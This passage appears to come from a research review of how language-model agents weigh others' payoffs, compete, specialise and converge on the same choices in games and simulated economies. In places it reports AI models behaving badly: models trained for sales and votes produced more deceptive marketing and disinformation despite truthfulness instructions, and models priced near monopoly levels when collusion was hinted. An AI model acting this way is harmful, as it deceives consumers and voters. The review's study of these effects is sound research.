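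Instructions about a different trait, such as attitude to risk, can also change agents' apparent concern for others. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B made decisions in pairs, with personas that differed in their attitude to risk. The agents' average weight on their partner's payoff was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people. It was 0.31 when both agents had risk-seeking personas and 0.00 when one was risk-seeking and the other neutral.

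### Do the measured preferences predict play?

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared simple choice tests with play in social dilemmas. Three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, each took 15 choice tests and played a public goods game, a game about avoiding a shared loss, and a game about a shared resource. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt.

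In the choice tests, the models weighted the partner's payoff about as heavily as their own. In the games, they gave it almost no weight and earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. The estimated weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier findings of high guilt. An agent that is ahead and values both payoffs equally behaves like one with β = 0.5, so some of what other studies call guilt may be ordinary altruism. Abels and colleagues also used a single weight for being ahead and being behind. A status seeker with α = 1 and β = −1 could therefore appear indifferent to inequality if it was ahead as often as behind, because the two effects would cancel.

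Explicit instructions predicted play much better than the choice tests did. Models told to care only about reducing inequality averaged a weight of 0.98 in the games, against a target of 1. Those told to care only about increasing it averaged −0.99. Models followed intermediate instructions less precisely, with a target of −0.5 producing a weight of −0.27. Researchers can therefore use prompts alone to give groups within a population different objectives, at least when the instructions are extreme.

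Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when offered outcomes they prefer in choice tests. They conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model outside those tests.

### Training preferences in

Lu and colleagues tried to give GPT-4o more consistent preferences by fine-tuning it. They made one selfish version and one "moral" version, which gave equal weight to its own expected payoff and to what it would earn if everyone acted as it did. They trained each version on 400 prisoner's dilemmas, each with worked calculations and the best answer. Describing the same preferences in a prompt had not produced stable behaviour.

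| Decision | Original | Selfish version | Moral version | A truly selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator (prisoner's dilemma) | 98% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Return money (trust game) | 95% | 55% | 88% | 0% |
| Accept an unequal split (ultimatum game) | 92% | 56% | 49% | 100% |

The selfish version learned to play the second mover perfectly in the training game, but only partly applied what it had learned to the trust game. In the ultimatum game, training moved it away from selfish play. It never accepted an offer of 15 out of 100, even though rejecting left it with 10. The model seems to have learned the answers to one type of game better than the objective behind them.

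The training did affect behaviour in a more distant setting, a simulated market with two firms. When the prompt hinted at collusion, the original model set prices close to the monopoly level, the selfish version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive equilibrium price. When the prompt stressed competition, the selfish version priced at the equilibrium and the moral version well below it.

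Neither version learned inequity aversion. Lu and colleagues filtered most of their examples to exclude cases where an inequity-averse player would give the same answer. No published study appears to have trained a population of language models on an inequity-averse objective and measured whether its members become more alike or split into groups. The evidence on groups comes from agents with other objectives, or with no objective beyond their prompts.

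### Competing with a rival

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight models respond to a rival's score. A model chose among four pairs of payoffs, learned whether it was ahead or behind, and could then revise its choice. It could revise again after seeing the rival's supposed choice. The study ran 896 conversations for each of three sets of payoffs. Some models gave up points to reduce the rival's advantage, while others simply maximised their own points.

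One set of options gave the model and its rival, respectively, 5 and 7, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. A selfish agent takes the first option, and an agent with the difference objective takes the last. The second option suits both a status seeker with α = 1 and β = −1 and an inequity-averse agent with α = 4 and β = 0.6. Giving up a point to overtake the rival therefore doesn't prove that a model prefers being ahead.

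Training for success with an audience can also change how models compete. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models for sales, votes and social-media engagement in simulations. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Vote share is a relative payoff, since one candidate's gain is another's loss, but these figures don't show whether the competing models became alike.

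### Copies, shared training and incentives

Language-model agents can behave alike because they are copies of one model, because different models learned from similar data, or because the situation rewards matching. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes better than the other studies here. The researchers gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. One treatment rewarded any valid answer, a second rewarded giving the same answer as a partner, and a third rewarded giving a different one.

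When there was no incentive to match, two copies of any of the 16 models gave the same answer more often than two people did. When matching was rewarded, copies agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Two agents would agree about 27% of the time if they chose at random from about four answers, and 4% of the time if they chose from 25.

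The three treatments isolate the effect of incentives, and pairing different models isolates the effect of being paired with a copy. Mixed pairs agreed less than pairs of copies in every treatment, but they still differed from people, though by less. Similar training data may explain the remaining differences, but so may similar training methods.

In games like Chicken, selfish agents need to take opposite roles, so difficulty in choosing different actions matters. Two copies with identical prompts, no memory and two possible moves choose different moves at most half the time, and they reach half only if each randomises evenly. Ballestero and colleagues found that more random output reduced agreement in all three treatments, which helped agents differ but made matching harder. Personas had the same effect. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy had little effect on outcomes.

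Copies can also settle on the same convention every time. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) studied populations of Llama-3-70B-Instruct agents that had to agree on a name. When the options were the 26 letters of the alphabet, the populations settled on "A" across 20 simulations. Agents without memory already favoured "A" in a control of 480 answers, and this shared bias explains the choice of letter. The separately trained agents playing Chicken in the last section, by contrast, formed hundreds of different hierarchies.

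The evidence for similarity across models is less settled. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended question from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same question resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity may be real. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the effect in most of 13 languages across 23 models, but its causes remain unclear. Comparisons of this kind can't separate shared habits from a response to the task unless they include a treatment that changes the incentives.

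Agents' choices also become more uniform when they can see what others choose. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), 13 populations, each using a different model, chose among 48 songs. The Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares averaged 0.446 when agents chose independently, 0.706 when they had weak information about others' choices, and 0.794 when that information was strong. The coefficient measures inequality among songs, not agents, and it rises because the agents' choices become more alike. The models' existing tastes can't explain the increase, because they also shaped the independent choices.

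### Roles and lasting inequality

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), groups of language-model agents also settled into a stable division of labour without a central coordinator. The study's measure of how fixed the roles were reached 0.972 when skills were symmetric and 0.985 when they were complementary. Differences in skill sped up specialisation but were not necessary for it. Similarly, agents with the same reward became cleaners and pickers in Cleanup.

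Larger groups may share the work less evenly. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) measured how much reasoning each agent contributed. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.20 in groups of 8 to 0.39 in groups of 512. A small part of the rise is automatic, since the highest possible value is 0.875 for 8 agents and almost 1 for 512. The figures also don't show whether the same agents did most of the work every time.

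Two public deployments recorded unequal payoffs. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), a simulated society, median wealth ranged from 26,000 coins for cleaners to 7.97 million for chief executives, and education explained about a third of the variation in log wealth. Occupation and education are features of the simulated economy, so these wealth gaps are weak evidence that the agents' preferences created the classes.

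*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) describes a smaller economy with 22 places for agents. The Gini coefficient of its main reward measure, which reflects taxes and refunds, stayed near 0.58 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.72) across three snapshots spanning less than three days in October 2026. This stability could mean that the same agents stay at the top over the long term, or that agents had not yet had time to change rank.
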